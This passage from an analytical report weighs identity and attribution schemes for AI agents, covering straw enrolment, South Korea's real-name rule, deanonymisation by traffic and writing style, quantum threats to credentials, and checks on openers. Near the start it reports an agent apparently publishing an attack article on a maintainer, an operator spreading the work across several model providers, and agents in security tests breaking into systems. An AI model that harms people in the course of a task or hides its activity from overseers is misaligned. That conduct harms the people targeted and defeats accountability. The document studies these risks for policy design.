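The operator eventually came forward anonymously. In the statement The Shamblog published, the operator called the project a social experiment and denied having ordered or reviewed the article. They had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh couldn't verify any of this. He put the chance that the agent had acted without direction at 75%, that the operator had directed the attack at 20%, and that a human had posed as an agent at 5%.

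An enrolled name would have given Shambaugh someone to hold to account, so this case supports identity schemes better than the other two incidents do. But a name alone wouldn't have shown whether the operator ordered the attack. To find that out, Shambaugh would have needed the operator's messages to the agent.

A name on record can also belong to a straw principal, someone who enrols on behalf of a person who wants to stay hidden. He and colleagues expect criminals to recruit, pay or coerce such people, or to steal their identities, because every real-name system has produced a market in verified accounts. Their scheme makes straws easy to use, since one face check lets a person link any number of agents.

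Suppose a fraudster pays a straw £200 to enrol and link 100 agents, each of which steals £400 of goods. The fraudster spends £2 per agent and takes £40,000. If the issuer allowed only five agents per person, the fraudster would need 20 straws, costing £4,000, which is still only a tenth of the takings. Repeated face checks would raise the cost further and give a straw more chances to back out, but honest users would have to do them too. A trace to a paid straw may still help the police, who can ask who paid, but the shop is unlikely to recover £40,000 from someone who enrolled for £200.

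Renting an established account also attracts fraudsters because services already trust it. If a good record carries over from one service to another, as supporters of lasting identities want, the account becomes worth more to rent.

Companies create a similar problem, because a state register can show that a company exists but not that it has any money or that the listed director is really in charge. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina and Delaware are considering new kinds of legal entity that AI agents would operate. They warn that people could use legal personhood for agents to evade liability. Lawmakers could require such an entity to have a human owner on record, but that person might be standing in for someone else. A compulsory deposit or insurance policy would protect victims better, since they could collect without identifying who really controlled the entity.

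### Operators who do not enrol

A malicious operator can avoid all these checks by never joining an identity scheme. Supporters reply that services can refuse to deal with an agent that has no credential. Hadfield and colleagues would ask agents for identification only at consequential steps, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and making biological materials. People similarly need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

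Checks at these points could make some very serious crimes harder, because a large operation is likely to need money and computing power. But none of the three incidents required passing such a check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers and got in through software flaws and other people's credentials. MJ Rathbun needed only a GitHub account, a website and access to AI models, and the fake identities in AISI's test needed only GitHub accounts.

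To catch cases like the last two, GitHub would have to require a credential from anyone who opened an account or submitted code. It couldn't limit the requirement to agents, since an operator could have an agent pose as a human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can create friction for people who must prove they aren't AI. By accepting a personhood credential that allows each person one account, GitHub could keep users anonymous and still stop one person from creating several fake identities. That would have made AISI's fake accounts harder to create, but Shambaugh couldn't have used it to find out who ran MJ Rathbun.

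Three incidents are too few to show how much harm passes through checkpoints, and two of them came from security tests with safeguards switched off. Payment fraud is a better case for the supporters, because every order goes to a shop that can require a credential before shipping. But Arkose Labs puts the share of legitimate sessions without verified identity at 97.7%. If that is typical, a shop that required credentials now would lose nearly all its honest agent customers. Strict checks could also push agents elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues worry that agents shut out of ordinary banking would turn to cryptocurrencies, where transactions are harder to oversee and reverse.

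The objection is weaker for careless operators than for criminals. OpenAI and AISI had no apparent reason to hide, and MJ Rathbun's operator, if the anonymous statement is true, didn't intend to hurt anyone. Operators like these might well enrol if a service required it.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea applied a similar requirement to people. From 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted on their public boards. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), an English translation of its 2012 ruling, explains that lawmakers wanted to deter abuse and help victims find the person responsible. Sites had to keep the identity information until six months after a post came down but didn't have to display names, so the rule was closer to identity escrow than public naming. It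 covered 35 sites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users.

The effect on abuse was modest. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) reports a study by the communications regulator in which malicious comments fell from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, a drop of about one-fifteenth.

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found a clearer change among some users. They collected about two million posts from a political forum where people used nicknames, and counted those containing any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions. They compared periods before and after the law, using the same months of the previous year as a check. The share of abusive posts fell, mainly because frequent posters wrote fewer of them, and did not change substantially among occasional posters. The law had no effect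 on a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names.

Cho and Kim also note that most large sites had already checked identities at sign-up, so the law may have made many existing members no easier to trace. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from publicity about the law or fear of prosecution. If agents' operators respond in the same way, identity rules would do more to restrain operators with an established account to protect than those who need an account only once.

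People also found ways around the rule. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) reports that YouTube declined to comply in 2009 and turned off uploads for its Korean country setting, which users could change. An agent's operator could probably switch to a foreign service just as easily. A data breach in South Korea also exposed information about more than 35 million people. Sites checked identities partly by name and resident registration number, so leaks of such details can help one person enrol as another.

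The court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that the court had found no proof that the rule had reduced libel or false rumours. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cho and Kim, who counted rude words rather than illegal posts. The court has since accepted narrower requirements. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that it upheld identity checks on public institutions' message boards.

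The Korean evidence concerns people's speech, so it's only a rough guide to fraud by agents. It's also more useful for judging deterrence than tracing, because neither the regulator's figures nor Cho and Kim's study measured how often victims found the right person or received compensation.

### Finding out which link fails

Better incident data could settle much of this dispute. Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies regularly publish "model deployment cards" reporting how their models behave after release, including misuse and incidents referred to the police. For each serious incident, companies could also state on the cards what evidence tied the action to an agent, whether the rightful holder controlled the key, and whether the agent was following its principal's instructions. They could add whether the principal on record was the person actually in charge, and whether the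 victim recovered anything.

Companies can't report on agents that people run privately with downloadable models, so services and victims would have to contribute records too. A simple count of traces, like the one He and colleagues have promised for China's system, would not be enough, because it would count a trace that ended at a stand-in the same as one that reached the culprit. If most failures involved stolen keys or hijacked agents, enrolling more people would help little, and the money would be better spent on security. If most involved agents that nobody had enrolled, as in Shambaugh's case, services would have a much stronger case for demanding credentials.

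## Whether per-task identities stay unlinkable in use

Proofs that credentials are unlinkable cover only the credentials themselves. In the anonymity game for group signatures, the attacker's only clue to the signer is the signature. In practice, customers also differ in what they send, where they send it from and when, which gives an attacker more clues. Even if the woman's agent used a new identity with an unlinkable credential for each of her four errands, the clinic and the letting agency could still match her by the phone number she asked both to call.

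A credential's own fields can also make its holder recognisable. Cloudflare describes a simple design in which the service sees and sets a counter of the customer's remaining requests. A pizzeria using this design could give one customer an unusual counter value and recognise it when she next orders. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) prevent this by hiding the balance, but any field that a service or issuer can choose and later see can be used in the same way.

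### Counting what leaks

Each leaked bit of information halves the number of principals who could be behind an action. If $N$ principals are possible and $b$ bits leak, about $N/2^b$ remain. Among 1,000,000 principals, 12 bits leave about 244 candidates and 20 bits leave about one. A detail shared by a fraction $p$ of principals reveals $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rare details reveal the most. The table compares two ways of filling in the same three fields.

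| Field | Revealing choice | Bits | Safer choice | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A private bank with 600 clients | 10.7 | A bank with 250,000 customers | 2.0 |
| Expiry | An exact day within the next year | 8.5 | A month | 3.6 |
| Permission | One that 1 in 200 people grant | 7.6 | One that half of people grant | 1.0 |
| Total | Almost certainly only her | 26.9 | About 10,400 people left | 6.6 |

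Adding the bits is correct only if the details are independent. If the private bank's clients are especially likely to grant the unusual permission, the two details together reveal less than the sum. An agent can also reveal less by proving in zero knowledge that its credential hasn't expired, without showing the expiry date.

Linking two errands to the same person usually takes fewer bits of information than naming that person. Suppose the clinic's inquiry reveals 12 bits about the woman, and the letting agency can check the same details on 1,000 other enquiries. On average, about 0.24 of those would match by chance. The two businesses could be fairly confident that a match was the same woman, even though 244 people in the whole population fit the description.

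Everyday details, such as the postcode, birth date and gender that a clinic may well ask for, quickly use up the 20 bits. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that these three details were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

### Payment, delivery and timing

Some errands can't be anonymous, however good the credential is. If the woman's agent pays the shop and the letting agency with the same card, they can match her by its number. A virtual card with a different number for each business would prevent this, but the bank would still see every payment. Chaum's banknotes would hide the payments from the bank too, but the shop would still need somewhere to send the goods. A home address narrows a million principals to one household, while a parcel locker that 2,000 of them use would reveal only about 9 bits of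 identifying information.

The network address of a user's agent depends on where the agent runs. If it runs at home, every service sees the same household connection. If it runs on a large platform, services see a data centre's address and software that looks the same for every customer. Cloudflare complains that this makes it hard to tell honest users from malicious ones, but it also helps the user's privacy.

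Timing can link tasks that start from one instruction. If a platform's million customers each run four tasks a day, spread evenly, about 46 tasks start every second. Two services that knew their requests had started in the same second would have few other tasks to rule out. If the platform delayed each task by a random time of up to an hour, the window would contain about 167,000 tasks. That delay would be acceptable for a flat search but frustrating for someone trying to buy concert tickets. He et al. also note that requiring a presentation for every call, instead of once per session, strengthens attribution but gives a service more records to link.

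### What an observer on the network can infer

Encryption hides what an agent sends to a clinic, but usually not the fact that it contacted one. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested what an internet provider could learn from the domains an agent visits. They used research agents, which typically visited 70 to 140 domains to answer one question.

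In their main test, Jeong and colleagues gave a language model five examples, each pairing a list of domains with the question behind it. The model then guessed the questions behind 20 new lists, and another model scored the guesses from 0 to 1. The guesses averaged 0.77 for matching the user's goal and 0.52 for matching the specific subject. They report recovering over 73% of the prompts' "functional and domain knowledge", but this figure is a similarity score, not the share of questions recovered.

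They also invented people with 32 traits each and simulated a week of their browsing. After three sessions, the attack inferred 6 to 10 traits with a score above 0.7 for most of these people. After seven, it usually inferred 12 to 14, and at most 19. These results probably overstate the danger somewhat, because the researchers had worked five of each person's traits into the questions and some traits are easy to guess anyway. For example, the attack scored 0.90 on whether someone was a military veteran, but guessing "no" every time would also do well.

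Per-task identities don't stop an internet provider from linking a customer's tasks, because the provider carries all of the customer's traffic and can group it by connection. A virtual private network (VPN) would hide the domains the agent visits from the provider, though the VPN company could then see them. Running the agent in the cloud also hides the domains from the provider, but the user's connection to the agent can still reveal some information.

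In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to identify which of 50 specialised agents someone was using from the size and timing of encrypted packets, with 86.7% accuracy. They used the mix of agents to guess a person's occupation from 12 broad categories. The right category was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and for 69.1% of 49 real participants. Picking three categories at random would succeed 25% of the time. Correctly narrowing the 12 categories to three gives only about two bits of information if the categories are equal in size, and the method would reveal less about someone who used one general-purpose agent for everything.

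Later work describes both better attacks and their practical limits. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a benchmark that identified the underlying model from encrypted traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy. It adds that an attacker needs classifiers trained for each agent and provider, as well as access to the network path, and that the result is still probabilistic and doesn't name a user. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) suggests that training data is becoming easier to collect, since its researchers had AI agents play different people on real websites and recorded the traffic.

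Jeong and colleagues tested two defences. The first had the agent research five decoy questions alongside each real one, which lowered the score for matching the user's goal from 0.77 to 0.57 but required about six times as much browsing. The second exposed only a tenth of the domains, which lowered the score to 0.61 and hardly changed a model's rating of the agent's reports. Agents could probably visit far fewer sites without doing worse research. Decoys are less useful for an agent that acts, because it can't place five fake orders to hide a real one.

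### Recognising someone by their writing

A service can also try to recognise a principal from the text that an agent sends. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web search or list of candidates. In one test, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews that had been written for a 2020 machine-learning conference and never made public. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) also reports that models were better than people at identifying who wrote scientific text, with models right 42% of the time and human researchers 11%.

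Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, but its success depended heavily on how much the user had already published. It named the account for 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with none. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, so an attacker could ignore its less confident guesses and act on the rest.

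Agents usually write their own messages, which makes it harder to identify the people behind them from writing style. Desai and colleagues found that models could name the person behind only 1–4% of public reviews that a detector had classed as AI-written. Such text reveals more about which company's model wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If those three companies had equal shares of the agent market, knowing the company would reveal about 1.6 bits of identifying information about the woman.

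However, rewording a text can leave identifying facts in place. Fable 5.2 named 80% of public reviewers who cited their own work, compared with 17% of those who didn't. Desai and colleagues also had a model rewrite texts to disguise their authors' style. This reduced Opus 5.5's success rate from about 41% to 15% on private reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, but only from 35% to 31% on research papers. *I Am No One* (2026) proposes a more targeted defence, which first profiles an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. Neither kind of rewriting can hide the subject of a message, and the woman's agent has to tell the clinic which treatment she wants.

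### Making mass tracking expensive

Supporters of per-task identities reply that imperfect unlinkability can still be useful. If tracking someone takes effort for every task, companies and governments may be able to follow a few people but not everyone.

The best evidence that identities become easier to link as details accumulate comes from Lermen and colleagues, who split Reddit users' film comments into two sets and had language models match them up. When tuned so that 90% of its matches were correct, the attack identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A lasting pseudonym accumulates such details, while a per-task identity gives each service only a few. Jeong and colleagues' comparison of three and seven sessions also supports this, as does Zhang and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose with the number of agents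 they observed.

In another of Lermen and colleagues' experiments, an AI agent searched the web for the people behind edited Hacker News profiles, at $1–$4 per profile. It correctly identified 67% of 338 users. These users were probably easier to identify than average, because they had all publicly linked their real names before the researchers removed the links. At those prices, investigating a million lasting pseudonyms would cost roughly $1–4 million once. If each person instead used four new identities a day, investigating them all would cost roughly $4–16 million every day, and each profile would contain much less information. Investigating one person's four identities from one day would still cost no more than about $16.

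This protection is likely to weaken as models get cheaper and better. Lermen and colleagues think language models threaten privacy mainly by cutting the cost of work that a skilled investigator could already do, and Desai and colleagues' method needs only one prompt per text. Hiding among more people may not help much either. When Lermen and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people they identified fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. The increase adds about 6.5 bits of uncertainty, and a detailed profile can easily contain more identifying information than that. None of these experiments gave agents per-task identities and measured how often services could link them, so their evidence is indirect.

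### Signatures that someone can open later

An attacker can also store signed requests now and wait for a quantum computer. This is a serious problem for group signatures, which contain the signer's identity encrypted to an opener. A quantum computer could work out the opener's secret key from the public key, and that single calculation would reveal who made every signature under that key. Giving the opener a new key wouldn't protect the old signatures.

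BBS presentations and Chaum's blind signatures are equally consistent with every possible holder, so a quantum computer could forge new ones but couldn't find out who had used the old ones.

| What a service has stored | What a quantum computer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Boneh and colleagues' group signatures, or any credential with an identity encrypted in a similar way | Find the signer's identity |
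| DAA and EPID signatures, ARC tags, and pairwise pseudonyms made by raising a base to a secret power | Link one member's actions |
| Registry pseudonyms made with a keyed function | Forge signatures, but not link pseudonyms without the key or the registry's records |
| Blind-signature tokens, ACT, and BBS presentations without a pseudonym or an encrypted identity | Forge new credentials, but not identify past holders |
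| DGSP signatures, which use hash functions | Nothing useful, as far as anyone knows |

Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025) warns that anonymous credentials are vulnerable to quantum computers. How soon issuers need to act depends on the type of vulnerability. If a future attacker could only forge the credentials, issuers have until a quantum computer exists to replace them. Encryption that hides people's names needs replacing now, because each day of use adds to what an attacker can later read.

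### Quantum-resistant credentials

Quantum-resistant versions exist, but most are still large. Many rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where certain short distances are hard to find. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) describes how lattice-based blind signatures shrank from about 7.9 MB to 22 KB. It also describes an anonymous credential of roughly 120 KB. If every presentation were that size, an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day would send 120 MB, about 60 times what Cloudflare measured for ACT.

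Part of the difficulty is that the standard quantum-resistant signatures weren't designed for zero-knowledge proofs. The cryptographer Seiler notes in workshop slides that signatures like BBS, which are easy to prove things about, have no quantum-resistant replacement yet. The new standards use hash functions that require a lot of computation inside a proof, so researchers are trying variants with hash functions better suited to proofs.

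The proofs in *PCC* (2026) are 7.344 KB under every access rule tested, and the scheme uses quantum-resistant signatures when one party delegates to another. But it makes the proofs with Halo2, which normally relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer could probably forge them. Cloudflare judged in 2025 that the field was "close to a practical solution", which seems fair for occasional use but optimistic for busy agents.

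### The November 2026 lattice results

*Practical Post-Quantum Signatures for Privacy* (2024) presents a single lattice design for anonymous credentials, group signatures and blind signatures. Its security depends on Module-SIS, a problem on lattices with extra algebraic structure added for efficiency. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems on lattices with this kind of structure.

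CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured block and $k$, the rank, is the number of blocks. The time grows much more slowly with $n$ than cryptographers had expected, but very quickly with $k$. The current NIST standards keep $n$ at 256 and increase $k$ for more security. CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use the standards to change nothing for now.

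The results therefore bear on the assumptions behind lattice-based credentials but don't break them. CIRG estimated the resources the attack would need against the NIST standards, and a credential scheme with different values of $n$ and $k$ would need its own estimate. CIRG also expects the attack to improve. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources a higher rank requires. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using them, but unstructured lattices are less efficient. DGSP does not use lattices.

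Lattice credentials can protect privacy less well than BBS credentials. Lattice schemes usually hide the holder only while the underlying problem remains hard, whereas BBS presentations hide the holder however much computing power an attacker has. An issuer that replaced BBS with a lattice scheme would gain protection against forgery, but a later breakthrough in solving the lattice problem could expose everyone who had used the new credentials.

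Schemes with an opener can't avoid this risk, because a public key always contains enough information for an attacker with unlimited computing power to find the private one. CIRG recommends hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations. If an agent encrypted the woman's identity in two layers, one conventional and one quantum-resistant, an attacker would have to break both, though the proof that the layers contained the right name would be larger. Services could also delete signed requests once the time for complaints had passed. This would protect her even if both layers were later broken, unless someone had already copied the requests.

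## Whether the power to identify can be kept within bounds

The opener can unmask old signatures without a quantum computer. It may do so for a good reason or a bad one, or because a court has ordered it to, and a thief who has its key can do the same. Cryptographers and governments have argued about a similar power since the 1990s, when the question was whether police should have a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages.

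### The objections to exceptional access

In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a master key that the government would hold in escrow. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) argued that any such system would be dangerous, however its designers stored the keys. Many of the same experts repeated the case two decades later, when American and British leaders asked for "exceptional access" to encrypted data. *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann et al., 2015) summarises their arguments, which apply in part to openers.

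One objection to escrow is that it creates a target. A key that unlocks many people's secrets justifies an expensive attack, and an attacker who can't break in can bribe or blackmail the staff. Neumann et al. mention Chinese hackers who broke into Google and reached its database of surveillance targets. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to China had compromised several telecommunications companies, stolen call records and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. An opener's case files would also be worth stealing, since they would show whom the authorities were interested in.

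Escrow also adds complexity. Abelson and colleagues counted more than 17,000 law-enforcement organisations in the United States that might ask for a key, and the rules of the time required an answer within two hours, day or night. Staff would have little time to spot a forged request. Someone who stole a police officer's signing key could request many escrowed keys. Even the Clipper system, which the National Security Agency designed, had several flaws.

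The last objection is that if one government gets access, others will demand it too. Neumann et al. ask whether a British developer would have to help the Chinese police if people in China used its messaging app. An opener would face the same question whenever an agent's principal and the complaining service were in different countries.

He and colleagues respond to these objections for China's national scheme. They argue that dividing the link across two agencies removes the single target, and that using institutions instead of new cryptography avoids some of the complexity. They concede that their design doesn't answer the argument about precedent.

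An opener is less dangerous than Clipper in one respect, because its key reveals who signed a request, not the contents of private conversations. Many of the difficulties with Clipper also came from the demand for fast, secret access to everything. An ombudsman who handles fraud complaints could keep the key offline, take three weeks over each case and tell the person concerned. The objections are much weaker against such an opener, as long as it continues to work this way.

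### Function creep and the AN.ON case

Function creep occurs when a power is gradually used for purposes beyond its original one. An authority allowed to trace agents for serious crimes may go on to trace them for minor offences, civil disputes and routine surveillance. In *Revocable Anonymity*, Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath saw this danger in the EU's Data Retention Directive, which let national legislatures, almost at will, extend how long companies kept connection records and choose which crimes justified access.

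A German case from 2003 shows how quickly the power to identify users can appear. AN.ON was a research project that hid its users' web browsing by passing it through a chain of servers. *Report on the Criminal Justice Process against "AN.ON"* (Bäumler, Federrath and Golembiewski, 2003) describes what happened when the police became interested in the project.

1. On 23 June, state police investigating a child pornography case asked for a user's IP address. AN.ON kept no such records.
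2. The police asked whether AN.ON could identify visitors to a particular site in future. Staff said that it could, given a court order, and the project added a logging function to its software.
3. In early July, federal police sent an order from a Frankfurt court. It relied on a law about records that a provider already has, not the stricter law on recording future communications. Read literally, the order covered everyone using one of AN.ON's shared addresses. Only the police's cover letter named the site they wanted to watch.
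4. AN.ON appealed but had to comply in the meantime. It logged only visits to the named site and didn't tell its users, who found the new function in the published source code.
5. A higher court suspended the order on 11 July. The news took 46 days to reach AN.ON, and during that time the software logged one visit.
6. On 30 August, police went to the home of a university institute's director with a search-and-seizure order and took the record.
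7. On 15 September, the higher court ruled that the original order had no legal basis.

The court protected AN.ON's users in principle, but the police already had the record. EDRi's *Legal victory for German anonymiser AN.ON* (2003) reports that the project's founders also worried about plans in the upper house of parliament to change the law.

AN.ON had no opener when the police first approached it, but one was added afterwards, so leaving an opener out of a design doesn't guarantee that it will stay out. The new function could identify only people who visited after it was added. Blind signatures protect past users in the same way, whereas a scheme that has an opener from the start leaves them identifiable. One university also ran all the servers in AN.ON's most popular chain, so no independent operator could refuse to cooperate.

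### How the shop would get a name

The main argument for an opener is that victims need one. Hadfield and colleagues write that people harmed by untraceable agents "have no recourse". This claim is too strong for the shop in the running example, which sent the goods to an address and could ask the carrier or the payment company for help. The claim is more accurate for a hospital whose records an agent has destroyed, because that attack involves no parcel or payment.

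Predictions that investigators will be helpless deserve some caution. Neumann et al. recall that in 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible. Instead, police surveillance became more effective.

The shop's route to the woman's name depends on the scheme.

| Scheme | Who can supply the name | What the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Named agent | The shop itself | Its own records |
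| Requests signed by the platform | The platform | The platform's cooperation or a court order |
| Group signature | The opener, usually with the issuer's help | A complaint that meets the opener's rules |
| Registry or identity trust | The registry or trust | Legal process |
| China's national scheme | A legal authority | An authority willing to take the case |
| Anonymous credential without an opener | Nobody in the scheme | Delivery, payment or network records |

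Opening a signature takes milliseconds, so nearly all the delay comes from deciding whether to open it. In England, a court can order a third party involved in wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. This is called a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1973 case. The applicant usually pays the third party's costs as well as its own, so applying makes little sense over a single unpaid purchase of £400.

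Internet domain registration offers a cheaper model. Registrars, the companies that register domains, keep many owners' names private and decide for themselves whether to disclose them. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, ran a two-year pilot of a central service for requesting those names. Registrars approved 26% of requests and denied 55%. The other 19% were partly approved or concerned information already public.

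Decisions could be quick. Approvals in March 2025 took 3.3 days on average and denials just over a week, according to Domain Incite, an industry news site. But few people used the service, and Murphy (2025) counted only 91 requests that month. Registrars could also leave, and eight had already done so. Murphy reports that 19% of searches were for domains at registrars that didn't take part.

Tucows, one of the companies that left, has a wholesale business, OpenSRS, that handles requests itself. OpenSRS disclosed data in response to 80% of the 118 requests it received between January and March 2026 (OpenSRS, 2026). The two approval rates suggest that a victim's chances can depend heavily on who decides and how well the victim prepares the request. They don't show that OpenSRS is more willing to disclose data, because they cover different periods and probably different kinds of request.

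Some victims will also struggle with the procedure. ICANN's *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026) reports 77 complaints over seven months about disclosure requests. ICANN closed 47 as out of scope, sometimes because the person hadn't shown that they had asked the registrar for the data. Another 26 led to investigations.

If a shop could get a customer's name within days by filling in a form, a stalker who ran a shop could do the same. A signature on an order proves that the woman's key signed it, but not that she failed to pay. A dishonest shop could accept her money, report a fraud and learn who she was. The opener should therefore ask for payment records. It could also identify her privately, forward the claim and give her 14 days to pay or object before it told the shop anything. An honest customer could then settle a failed payment without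 losing her anonymity, and the shop would wait about two weeks longer for a cheat's name.

### Several openers in one country

Splitting the opener's key among several holders protects people from any one holder who is careless or corrupt. Abelson and colleagues objected that splitting a key in half at least doubles the cost, and that the reassembled key is a new weak point. Threshold opening still costs more than keeping the key whole, but it removes that weak point because the holders combine partial results and never reassemble the key.

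The protection depends on the holders failing independently. Suppose each of three holders has a 5% chance of leaking or misusing their share, and any two shares are enough to open a signature. The chance that at least two holders fail is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95)+(0.05)^3\approx 0.7\%,$$

which is much better than 5%. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the government compels all three at once. If $q$ is that chance and $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the chance of enough independent failures, the total is

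$$P=q+(1-q)P_{\text{ind}}\approx 2.7\%.$$

Requiring all three shares lowers the total only to about 2.0%, and even a hundred holders couldn't bring it below 2%. These percentages are invented, but there would be a minimum whatever the figures were. If all the holders are subject to one government, adding more holders doesn't protect people from that government.

The holders' roles can still make abuse harder. In the design by Mishra and Burkhart, for example, a privacy organisation can block openings if the police and the judge collude. *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors* (Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of protection adds only 13–16% to the computation on the user's device. However, a parliament could by law compel the organisation to cooperate or give its share to someone more compliant.

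After the AN.ON case, Federrath and his co-authors designed a scheme in which several server operators must cooperate before anyone can identify a user. The operators convert the encrypted identity into a form that only the police can read, so the operators themselves don't learn it. The scheme can also exempt chosen destinations from tracing. An agent scheme could likewise exempt general questions to clinics, which would limit what even a hostile government could find out.

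### Openers in different countries

If the three holders are in three different countries and opening a signature takes any two of them, no single government can compel enough holders to open one. No other way of sharing the key gives the woman much protection against her own government. The protection is weaker if two of the governments routinely help each other, and it does nothing if her own government can get her name from the platform's customer records.

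Foreign holders also make the shop's task harder. A shop with a £400 loss might not get a foreign body's attention. If each of three holders independently agrees to 90% of justified requests, at least two will agree to about 97% of them. Requiring all three to agree lowers the figure to 73% and lets any one country veto an investigation.

Choosing which countries can take part is itself a political decision. Neumann et al. ask who would decide which countries respect the rule of law enough to qualify.

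### Openings that a user can check

A proof of correct opening prevents the opener from naming the wrong person, but the opener can still name the right person for a bad reason or without telling anyone.

*Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015) describes a scheme that lets people find out later whether an authority could trace them. Each member gets a new certificate for each period, such as a month, containing a public key that her agent uses to encrypt her tag. If the authority has chosen to trace her, it can decrypt the tag; otherwise, nobody can. She can't tell during that period whether the authority can decrypt her tag.

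In the toy arithmetic modulo 23, the authority's secret is 3 and its real public key is $(4,18)$, because $4^3$ leaves a remainder of 18. There is also a dummy key, $(4,13)$, whose secret nobody knows, although anyone could work it out with numbers this small. The authority disguises a key by raising both numbers to the same random power. The power 2 turns the real key into $(16,2)$, and the power 3 turns the dummy into $(18,12)$. With numbers of a realistic size, the two disguised keys would look alike.

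Suppose the woman's certificate contains $(18,12)$. In the simplest case, her agent encrypts her tag, 9, by multiplying it by 12, which gives the pair $(18,16)$. If the authority tries to open it with its secret, it gets

$$\frac{16}{18^3}=\frac{16}{13}=3 \pmod{23},$$

which isn't her tag. At the end of the month, the authority must reveal the power it used. She raises $(4,13)$ to the power 3, gets $(18,12)$, and knows that the authority couldn't trace her that month. If it had given her the real key, it would have no such number to show her.

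Kohlweiss and Miers's scheme would expose mass tracing only after it had happened. An attacker who took over the authority could read everything until someone noticed. Kohlweiss and Miers therefore advise against using it where security matters most, unless the alternative is escrow with no accountability or no cryptographic protection at all. The scheme's signatures are also large, at 155 to 367 group elements in their examples, compared with three in Boneh, Boyen and Shacham's scheme.

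A more basic problem for the shop is that the authority must choose whom to trace before that person signs anything, and nobody suspects the woman until the payment fails. An extended version lets the authority trace earlier signatures, but only after she renews her certificate, which a cheat who abandons an identity after one fraud never does. The scheme is therefore better suited to watching a known suspect than to compensating a victim of unexpected fraud.

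*Mutual Accountability Layer* (Daza, Haque and colleagues, 2021) separates the power to identify people from the power to monitor attempts to do so. The manager has to account for every attempt, and nobody can falsely accuse an honest user or manager. This suits fraud cases better, since the manager can still open a signature after the event. In the running example, the ombudsman could open signatures while a consumer group and a university monitored its work. For anonymous credentials, *PAPR* (2023) similarly lets auditors verify whether an authority has learned who owns a particular credential.

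This kind of monitoring exposes secret openings, but someone must still judge whether an opening was justified and have the power to punish the opener if it wasn't. If the law allows tracing for trivial reasons, even a perfect record will contain many traces that were trivial but lawful.

### Logs, notice and expiry dates

A public log can show how often an opener uses its power. It should contain case numbers, dates and types of complaint but no names, or it will become a list of suspects. The log is reliable only if the opener can't open a signature without creating an entry. Kohlweiss and Miers suggest putting every certificate's key in a public ledger, so that the authority can prove in zero knowledge that it can trace at most, say, one member in a thousand.

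Notice gives a person the chance to contest the disclosure of their identity. It works best before the disclosure, because a court can't make the recipient forget a name. In a criminal investigation, early notice might let a suspect destroy evidence, so a law could allow notice to be delayed, up to a fixed limit. AN.ON's experience suggests that courts should also have to send corrections promptly, because a suspended order still does harm until the people obeying it learn of the suspension.

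He and colleagues recommend sunset rules, which make a power lapse unless lawmakers renew it, along with public statistics and an independent oversight body with real enforcement powers. Sunset rules force a regular debate about function creep, but a legislature can renew a power out of habit or widen it when renewing it.

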